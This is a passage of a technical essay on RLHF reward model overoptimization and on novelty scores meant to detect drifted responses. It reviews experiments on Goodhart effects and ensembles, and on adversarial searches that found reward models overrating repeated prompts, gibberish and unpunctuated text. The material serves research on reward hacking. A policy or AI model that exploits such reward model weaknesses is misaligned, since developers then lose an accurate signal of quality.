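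$$D^2(u,v) = \underbrace{(u-\mu_u)^{\top}\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}(u-\mu_u)}_{\text{prompt distance}} + \underbrace{(v-m(u))^{\top}S^{-1}(v-m(u))}_{\text{conditional distance}}$$

Here $m(u)$ is the response embedding that linear regression predicts from the prompt, and $S$ is the covariance of what the prediction leaves over:

$$m(u) = \mu_v + \Sigma_{vu}\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}(u-\mu_u), \qquad S = \Sigma_{vv} - \Sigma_{vu}\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}\Sigma_{uv}$$

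The first term of the sum is a prompt-only score, so with fixed prompts it only adds scatter. Suppose $u$ and $v$ have 100 dimensions each, and that drift raises the average squared conditional distance from 100 to 120. The conditional distance then distinguishes late responses from early ones with an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with about 0.75 for the joint distance. Drift raises both squared distances by the same average amount, but the prompt term doubles the variance of the joint squared distance.

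If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the developer can subtract one joint squared distance from the other for each prompt, which cancels the prompt term. However, a reward model usually returns a single vector for each prompt-response pair, and this vector does not split neatly into $u$ and $v$. Prompt information in that vector will still tend to add scatter.

### An example with two types of prompt

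Embedding the response alone can do more damage than adding noise. Consider an example in which length is the only feature, half the prompts are factual questions, and the other half ask for essays. Reference answers average 60 tokens (standard deviation 20) for the factual questions and 400 tokens (standard deviation 100) for the essays. Training then adds 80 tokens to every answer.

The pooled mean is 230 tokens. The pooled variance is the average variance within the two types, 5,200, plus the variance between their means, $170^2 = 28{,}900$. The total is 34,100, so the pooled standard deviation is about 185 tokens. Most of the variance comes from the difference in mean length between factual questions and essays.

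Before training, a typical factual answer is 0.92 pooled standard deviations below the mean length. After training, it has more than doubled in length to 140 tokens, yet it looks more normal on the pooled score, at only 0.49 below the mean. Compared with other factual answers, it is 4.0 standard deviations too long. Essays move further from the pooled mean, from 0.92 to 1.35 standard deviations above it, although 80 extra tokens are only 0.8 standard deviations for an essay.

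| Score | Typical factual answer, before and after | Typical essay, before and after | AUROC, late against early responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled distance | 0.92, 0.49 | 0.92, 1.35 | 0.43 |
| Distance from the mean for the prompt type, same spread for both types | 0, 1.11 | 0, 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the mean for the prompt type, own spread for each type | 0, 4.0 | 0, 0.8 | 0.79 |

The AUROCs are calculated for normally distributed lengths. The pooled score does slightly worse than random guessing, even though every answer has changed. The middle row shows how the joint Gaussian model would perform if it were given each prompt's type. It predicts the right mean for each type but uses the same spread for both, about 72 tokens, so its score understates the change in factual answers and overstates it in essays.

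If the developer subtracts the pooled distance from the reward, the policy gets a higher reward by padding its factual answers. The penalty keeps falling until the answer reaches 230 tokens. This score rates that length as the most normal, although only about 1% of reference answers are within ten tokens of it.

A nearest-neighbor score does better here. Out of 1,000 reference answers, about 190 are within ten tokens in length of a typical factual answer before training, and only one or two are afterwards. But this depends on there being nearly no reference answers with lengths between those of the two types. If the reference set also contained a few hundred recipes of around 140 tokens, the longer factual answers would have plenty of neighbors again.

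Batches are easier to monitor than single responses. The average length rises from 230 to 310 tokens, a difference of more than four standard errors in a sample of 100 responses. A pooled average can therefore show that the policy has changed, even when the pooled distance flags the wrong responses.

### Predicting the response from the prompt

A developer can use the second term of the Gaussian formula directly as a conditional score. To compute it, they fit a regression that predicts the response embedding from the prompt embedding, subtract the predicted embedding from the actual one, and take the Mahalanobis distance of the residual.

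The idea of judging a response against its context is older than RLHF. *Detection of Abnormal Input-Output Associations* (Hong, Liu and Hauskrecht, 2017) looks for responses that are unusual for their context, and warns that ordinary outlier detection can give incorrect results on this task. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) describes earlier methods that use regression to predict expected behavior from the context.

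Once the regression is fitted, this score takes little more compute than a pooled one. The developer needs an embedding of the prompt as well as the response, and two matrix multiplications instead of one. But fitting the regression takes a lot of data, because with 4,096 numbers on each side it has nearly 17 million coefficients, on top of the covariance matrix. A regression also fits its training data too closely, so the developer should estimate the covariance of the remainders on separate pairs.

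Two other errors can look like novelty. If the true relationship between prompts and responses isn't linear, the remainder includes the error from fitting a linear one. And if a prompt is unlike any in the reference set, the regression has to extrapolate, so an ordinary answer can get a high score. The score is conditional on the prompt only where the reference set has enough similar prompts.

### Sampling the reference policy

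The most direct method is to let the frozen reference policy answer the same prompt $k$ times and compare the new response with those answers. If $\bar v_x$ is the mean of their embeddings and $s_x$ is their typical distance from it, the score is

$$D_{\text{sample}}(x,y) = \frac{\lVert v - \bar v_x \rVert}{s_x}$$

For the Peru question, most samples would be one-line answers naming Lima, so a five-bullet answer would stand out regardless of what else the reference set contained.

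Generating the samples takes a lot of compute. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) measured how much running time several methods for estimating a model's uncertainty add. Methods that sampled five extra answers added 315% to 700% to the time needed for one answer, while methods based on embedding distances added 5.3% to 7.6%. In RLHF, the prompts and the reference policy stay fixed, so a developer can generate the samples once and reuse them at every checkpoint. Ten samples for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would come to 310,000 responses. A deployed model keeps getting new prompts, so developers can rarely reuse samples there.

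With few samples, the estimates of the mean and spread are rough. For one normally distributed feature, a developer who knows both exactly can flag 5% of ordinary responses with a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. If the developer estimates both from ten samples, the cutoff for the same 5% rises to 2.37, and with five samples it rises to 3.04. A factual answer that is 4.0 standard deviations too long will usually exceed these cutoffs, but an essay at 0.8 won't. Five samples are also far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions. The developer can share one matrix across prompts, but that brings back the error in the middle row of the table.

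Combining many prompts helps if the aim is to find out whether the policy has changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for customers who suspect that a provider has altered a language model. It compares two sets of prompt-response pairs using a similarity measure of the form

$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \mathbf{1}\{x = x'\}\;\tilde k(y,y')$$

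The factor $\mathbf{1}\{x=x'\}$ is 1 when the prompts are the same and 0 otherwise, so the test compares only responses to the same prompt. In the version that worked best, $\tilde k$ is the number of positions where two responses have the same token. The test reports a difference between the models if responses from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, an average of ten responses to each, and a false alarm rate of 5%. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had watermarked a model's output or stored its weights at lower precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A comparison on fixed prompts can therefore detect small amounts of drift. It also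 detects changes in numerical precision, which have nothing to do with a reward model, so a positive result is not evidence of exploitation.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test, which needs only one response per prompt from the suspect model. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the test typically uses 100 responses from the reference model for comparison. The test is based on how highly the reference model ranks the tokens in the suspect response. If the two models are the same, the resulting statistics are uniformly distributed across prompts. The tester must be able to run the reference model locally, which is always possible for an RLHF developer but often not for an outside customer.

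### Log-probabilities and the length problem

A language model already assigns a probability to every response, so the developer can skip embeddings and use the frozen reference policy's own estimate:

$$s(x,y) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This takes one pass of the reference policy over the response. RLHF with a KL penalty makes that pass anyway, so the extra cost is close to zero. The developer doesn't need a reference set to compute the score, but does need one to interpret it, because only other responses to the same prompt can show whether a score of 140 is high.

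The sum also grows with length. If ordinary text adds an average of 1 per token, an ordinary 400-token essay scores 400, while a very strange 60-token answer that adds 3 per token scores only 180. The score rises when responses become longer, which may help detect that drift, but a policy that became both stranger and shorter could look more normal than before.

The obvious remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) found that this nearly always improved the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs in translation and speech recognition. The exception was French text given to an English-to-German translation system. The system mostly copied the French words, and detection probably suffered because the only sign of unfamiliar input was a single token it failed to copy, which was hidden by averaging over a long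 sentence.

Average log-probabilities still depend on length. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that later tokens are easier to predict. After position 20, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens, so a longer response gets a higher average without being more normal.

Average log-probability also depends on how a response is laid out. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, had four models write 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems and scored them by average log-probability. The score favored solutions with long reasoning steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the argument could continue in several ways, and in a long step its low log-probability is averaged with those of more tokens. In their examples, an eight-token step averaged −2.15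 per token and a 67-token step averaged −0.41. Wang and colleagues reduced the bias by leaving out the first tokens, or by estimating their effect with a regression and subtracting it. Bulleted answers may have the same problem, since each bullet also starts with a token that may be hard to predict. If so, a policy that switches from paragraphs to bullets would change its average log-probability through layout alone.

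A ratio of two models' probabilities removes much of the length effect, because both models score the same tokens. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, using a Llama 2 model and a copy fine-tuned on newsgroup posts. The task was to detect texts from a different source, which were much shorter than the posts. The ratio got an AUROC of 1.000. Raw likelihood got 0.008, ranking the texts almost completely backwards, because the model assigned higher likelihoods to shorter texts.

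They then tried to detect questions outside a specialized model's field. They computed the likelihood ratio for the question alone, the model's answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question. With a mathematics model, the answer given the question did best on all three test sets, with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.99, while the question alone scored only 0.21 and 0.13 on two of them. With a legal model, the answer given the question scored below chance on all three, at 0.39, 0.13 and 0.005, and the answer alone did best, at 0.91, 0.89 and 0.99. Because the questions had changed, this was not a test of policy drift, but it is still a reason to check a likelihood ratio on the model at hand before relying on it.

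In RLHF, the natural ratio is that of the current policy to the reference policy. Its logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence in the training objective. For the idealized optimal policy, the logarithm has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The log-ratio is the proxy reward, rescaled and shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. In the earlier example with three answers to the Peru question, at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is −1.28 for "I don't know", −0.28 for "Lima" and 1.72 for the bullets, which is the same order as their rewards. A log-ratio therefore measures how strongly training has promoted a response rather than its quality.

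### Early tests, and the problem of several modes

When Ren and colleagues scored summaries and translations in 2022, they fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs and another to those of the training outputs. They also tried a *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the squared distance to a broad background collection:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(e) = D^2_{\text{train}}(e) - D^2_{\text{background}}(e)$$

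This discounts features that would be unusual in any collection, and highlights the ones that distinguish the training data from text in general.

On news from other publishers, the output distances worked better than the input distances. Besides the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues tested a collection from 38 publications. On that collection, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.799 for inputs and 0.933 for outputs. They suggest that the model's failures, such as repeated text or a copyright notice instead of a summary, look very different from normal summaries. On online discussions and chat transcripts, both distances were above 0.97.

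They report that input scores did better for translation. This is true for the relative distance, where input scores did better on eight of nine test sets by small margins, but output scores did better on eight of nine with the plain distance. On legal texts, which shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, neither distance worked for inputs or outputs (AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51).

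Both Gaussians are pooled, so neither represents which output belongs to which input. A fluent BBC-style summary of the wrong article would score as normal under both. All of these tests also used inputs from a new source and kept the model fixed, whereas RLHF changes the model and keeps the source of prompts fixed.

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) objected to using a single Gaussian, as the Mahalanobis distance does, because it assumes that the embeddings form one cluster. In text classification, developers can fit a separate Gaussian to each class, but generated text has no obvious classes. Their plots of translation models' embeddings show several clusters, with the overall mean marked among them. The worked example has the same problem, since its pooled mean of 230 tokens falls between the two types of answer. The plots show embeddings of the input sentences, so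 they are direct evidence about prompts but only suggestive about responses.

Their alternative uses the model's probabilities for the next token. One version measures how far these are from uniform, with no reference set. Another averages them over the whole output and finds the most similar average in a reference set, much like a nearest-neighbor score. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance was mixed:

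| Type of shift | Mahalanobis distance | Closest reference average | No reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different language | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Different subject | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Different kind of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The Mahalanobis distance assumes a single cluster, which is evidently wrong, but it still beat one of the two alternatives on two of the three shifts. It also took 3 milliseconds per input, while searching the reference set took about 90. Using more than about 1,200 reference examples improved the search little, so it may need much less data than estimating a large covariance matrix.

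### Unusual responses and bad responses

None of these formulas measures quality, so treating a rare response as a bad one is a further assumption, and early tests gave reason to doubt it. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. When the sources were pooled, the relative output distance had a rank correlation of 0.39 with poor ratings. Within the BBC articles the model was trained on, the correlation was only 0.05. The score could identify sources the model handled badly, but it could barely identify the bad summaries within a familiar source.

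Darrin and colleagues discarded the 20% of familiar sentences with the highest Mahalanobis distances. The average quality of the remaining translations, measured by overlap with human translations, stayed at 53.7, so the discarded translations were on average no worse than the rest. Discarding a similar share by log-likelihood raised the average to 58.1.

Later tests on language models gave similar results. Vazhentsev and colleagues used distances to reject poor outputs from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. On most of eleven datasets, a Mahalanobis distance computed from the average embedding of the response did about as well as random rejection. They got better results by scoring each token separately and by fitting the Gaussian only to responses they knew to be good. Restricting the reference set to good responses raised performance on two datasets by 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where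 0 is random and 1 is perfect. That gain came from information about quality, which a pure density score doesn't have.

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on their ability to detect unsupported statements, using three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four datasets. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were both among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. They suggest this may be because false answers come from the same model as true ones and don't have to look any different. In one combination, the number of tokens in the response beat all 46 scores, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 among responses of similar length. A novelty score that seems to detect bad responses may therefore be measuring length, and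 a developer can check this by comparing responses of similar length.

These studies tested fixed models for factual errors and poor translations. A reward model's errors could depend more on distance, because it learned its scores from a limited set of comparisons. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, for an idealized, infinitely wide network, the reward's error is very likely to be at most a constant plus a multiple of their distance score. But this is only an upper limit, so a distant response can still receive an accurate reward.

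## Overoptimization experiments that keep the prompts familiar

According to the covariance formula, the gap between proxy and gold reward grows because the reward model's errors differ between responses to the same prompt. Researchers can test this by training a reward model and optimizing a policy against it on the same kind of prompt. If the gold reward still falls, unfamiliar prompts cannot be the reason. Several experiments since 2022 have used this design, although most were run to answer other questions, such as how much data a reward model needs.

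### The 2022 scaling experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the setup that most later studies copy. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao who developed the test for altered models.) Human labels were too expensive for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of policy responses, each pair answering a single prompt, and always preferred the response with the higher gold reward. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward.

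All the prompts were instructions of the kind used for InstructGPT. The paper describes a single prompt distribution, with no shift between the prompts used for the comparisons and those used for optimization, so the proxies scored responses to familiar kinds of prompts throughout. The gold reward still rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

Two curves fit the gold reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, they are

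$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. A large $\alpha$ means that optimization pays off quickly, and a large $\beta$ means that the benefit soon disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, gold reward would peak at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and would be back at its starting value at $d = 5$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

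The researchers had no theory that predicted these formulas and chose them because they fit the data. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 6, but it also fit the new data when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons worked much better than making four passes over the same 2,000, which was no better than making one. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same.

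### One prompt, thousands of answers

The best-of-n results are the most useful for locating the problem because best-of-n does not train the policy. It only picks among an unchanged policy's responses, and the prompt stays the same however many responses are sampled. The source of the responses is familiar too, since the proxy was trained on comparisons between responses from the same policy. Changing only which response is picked is enough to make the gold reward fall.

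Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for a proxy with 12 million parameters. These are some of them:

| Candidates $n$ | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
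| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer is right with ten candidates but wrong with thirty. A prompt-only score would be the same in every row. The gold rewards for this riddle vary erratically, and the curves become smooth only when the researchers average over many questions.

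Some response scores could miss the tornado example too. Every answer in the table is sampled from the initial policy, so none has to be improbable under it. A score based on the reference policy's log-probabilities would detect the example only if the answers that the proxy overrates also tend to be improbable.

### Errors inside and outside the data's range

Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curves using a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

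*Regressional* Goodhart happens when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. A response with a very high proxy reward is then probably both good and lucky. If the gold reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

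With a variance of 1 for the gold reward and 0.5 for the noise, a rise of 3 in the proxy reward brings an expected rise of 2 in the gold reward. The gain is smaller than the proxy indicates, but more optimization never makes the policy worse. The proxy's errors can occur on responses that resemble thousands of others in the training data, so a novelty score would not detect them.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the policy leaves the range of the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, and the reward model learned to reward length. Beyond the lengths in the data, extra words eventually stop helping, but the reward keeps rising. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable. This is the kind of error a novelty score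 could detect, provided its input includes the response.

The researchers attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart cannot cause a fall under these assumptions. They inferred this from the shape of the curve and did not measure how far the winning responses were from the training data. They also acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could make the gold reward fall. Their results therefore show that the harmful errors occur in responses to familiar prompts, but not how many of those responses would look unusual.

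The classification has two more types. In *causal* Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality only because both have a common cause, such as informativeness, so selecting for length doesn't add information. This would affect the curves in a similar way to regressional Goodhart. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

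They also worked out what their formula implies about collecting fresh comparisons. If developers retrain the reward model so that training consists of $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$, the total gold reward is

$$k\,R_{\text{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single round would achieve. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, the one they associate with leaving the data's range. The prompts can be the same in every round, since what the new comparisons add is the policy's latest responses. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant between rounds and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

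### KL divergence and the amount of optimization

Unlike prompt-only novelty scores, KL divergence depends on the responses, and within one method it is a good gauge of how close a policy is to overoptimization. However, reinforcement learning reached the same stage at a much higher divergence than best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates adds only about 4. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A threshold that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for the other.

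Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the divergence is hard to interpret. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, which raises the divergence without any optimization. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

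In their runs, a KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at any given divergence, so it acted like stopping the run early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, because the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

The 2022 study varied the amount of comparison data but found no simple law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one in September 2026, using newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public collection of questions people have asked chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each. They then paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons.

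The 128 test prompts were new, but they came from the same collection as the training prompts and covered similar topics. For example, about a third of the prompts in both sets concerned coding. The same model wrote the test and training responses.

The paper proves, for a simplified model, that no policy can raise the average gold reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

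where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy close to the reference cannot concentrate on the best responses. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Rewards in the model are independent, so the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response. The best a policy can do is pick the highest-scoring relevant response among those $2M$, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

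In practice, this suggests letting the policy diverge by about $\log(pM)$, since smaller divergence leaves improvement unused and greater divergence risks optimizing errors.

In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger proxies. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit badly for all three.

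The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset had two prompts, and the largest had 1,000. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of more prompts from that of more responses. A proxy trained on two prompts was also tested mostly on unfamiliar prompts, unlike one trained on 1,000. For any single proxy, though, the test prompts were the same at every value of $n$, so the location of its peak depends on the selection of responses. The researchers list tests with human preferences and trained policies as future work.

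### Correcting the reward model for new responses

If the damage comes from a shift in responses, a correction that uses only response probabilities should help. Ackermann and colleagues built one by reweighting the old comparisons. For a comparison in which response $y_w$ beat response $y_l$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

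The prompt probability and the probability that a person prefers one response to the other both cancel out of the weights, because training the policy changes neither. They show that without such weights, even unlimited comparisons from the supervised model can leave the reward model with the wrong parameters for the current policy. This happens when the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere. It then fits them best on responses like those in its training data, and the policy moves away from those responses.

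The first demonstration used what amounts to a single prompt. Each response was a point in a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked responses accurately for the initial policy but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then fell. After two rounds of reweighting and retraining, the policy came close to the optimum, while standard training stagnated.

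They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and to answer short chatbot requests, and evaluated them on validation prompts from the same datasets. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to measure how often the policy's response beat the dataset's reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard training | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
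| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The policy improved in every row without new labels or prompts, though the gains on chatbot requests were small. Only the first row is an average over several training runs.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Ratios of response probabilities vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues applied an adjustment that caps them at 10, then flattened them further by raising them to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then about 1.002, and a comparison whose responses had become $10^{43}$ times less likely would still count for about 90% of its original weight. Weaker flattening brought no clear benefit.

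The method also computes the KL penalty against the previous stage's policy instead of the supervised model. In a single run with the smallest Pythia model, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The ablations don't include retraining the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. $P(x)$ cancels exactly, but these experiments are only modest evidence that reweighting responses accounts for the gains.

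### Reward models that agree at first and then diverge

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same comparisons to see where they disagreed. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

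The researchers then ran RLHF on the summarization task. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries for each prompt in the validation set and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement declined as training went on, even though the prompts were the same each time. It declined most with a weak KL penalty, and it was lowest between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Best-of-n had a similar effect. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

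These results suggest combining several reward models into an ensemble and lowering the reward where they disagree. One version subtracts the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their mean. However, two members can rank all answers to a prompt identically and still give rewards that differ by a constant. This difference would count as disagreement even though it has no bearing on which answer is better. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the rewards for each pair of answers toward zero.

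Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble fully stopped policies from exploiting reward model errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too wordy when it was for general quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. All the members of an ensemble overrated these outputs, so combining their scores didn't correct the error.

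Eisenstein and colleagues contrast this with a more optimistic paper, also from 2023, in which Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger argued that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization. Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for chatbot answers and summary quality. If human raters consistently like some feature, every member of the ensemble can learn that preference.

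The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each member's reward is the gold reward plus a shared bias $b(x,y)$ and an independent error with variance $s^2$. The mean of $m$ members then has the error

$$b(x,y) + \text{noise with variance } \frac{s^2}{m}$$

Averaging an ensemble of five reward models cuts the noise variance by 80% but leaves their shared bias unchanged. Disagreement between the members reflects only the noise, so if all five overrate bulleted answers by one point, that error doesn't show up in the disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for the aligned policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' biased average reward.

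### Searching for responses that reward models overrate

Ordinary RLHF finds a reward model's errors more or less by accident. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model $r_1$ and a second one, $r_2$. It works on the same prompts as RLHF, and the adversarial policy is rewarded for

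$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as long as $r_1$ is above the average for the ordinary policy's responses to that prompt. With $\lambda$ around 10, the search favors responses that the target scores well and the second model scores very badly.

The researchers first tested this with a synthetic gold model and 128 test prompts. They counted an attack as a success if the target scored the response above average but the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt, while a policy simply trained three times too long against the same target succeeded on 1.3%. Most of that policy's responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM shows how bad a highly rewarded response to a familiar prompt can be, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

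They then attacked three of the top reward models on a public leaderboard. Human annotators compared the adversarial responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them, and judged the attack successful in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The weaknesses were unrelated to the topic of the prompt. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

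The study also tested whether disagreement indicates low quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among adversarial ones. Penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise most of the time and help only in extreme cases. The stronger correlation is probably due in large part to how the search works. The target model scores nearly all adversarial responses highly, so disagreement mainly reflects how low the second model's score is, and that score is often accurate.

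Adding about 1,000 adversarial responses to the training comparisons, each paired with a better ordinary response, made the reward models much more robust. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. With real preference data, policies trained on the retrained reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on standard ones. Yet accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A test on ordinary comparisons can miss most of what makes a reward model exploitable, even when its prompts are representative.

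Like an ensemble, Adv-RM can miss responses that both reward models overrate, because its search does not select for them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that the method takes about three times as much computing time as standard RLHF.

### A reward that stayed accurate

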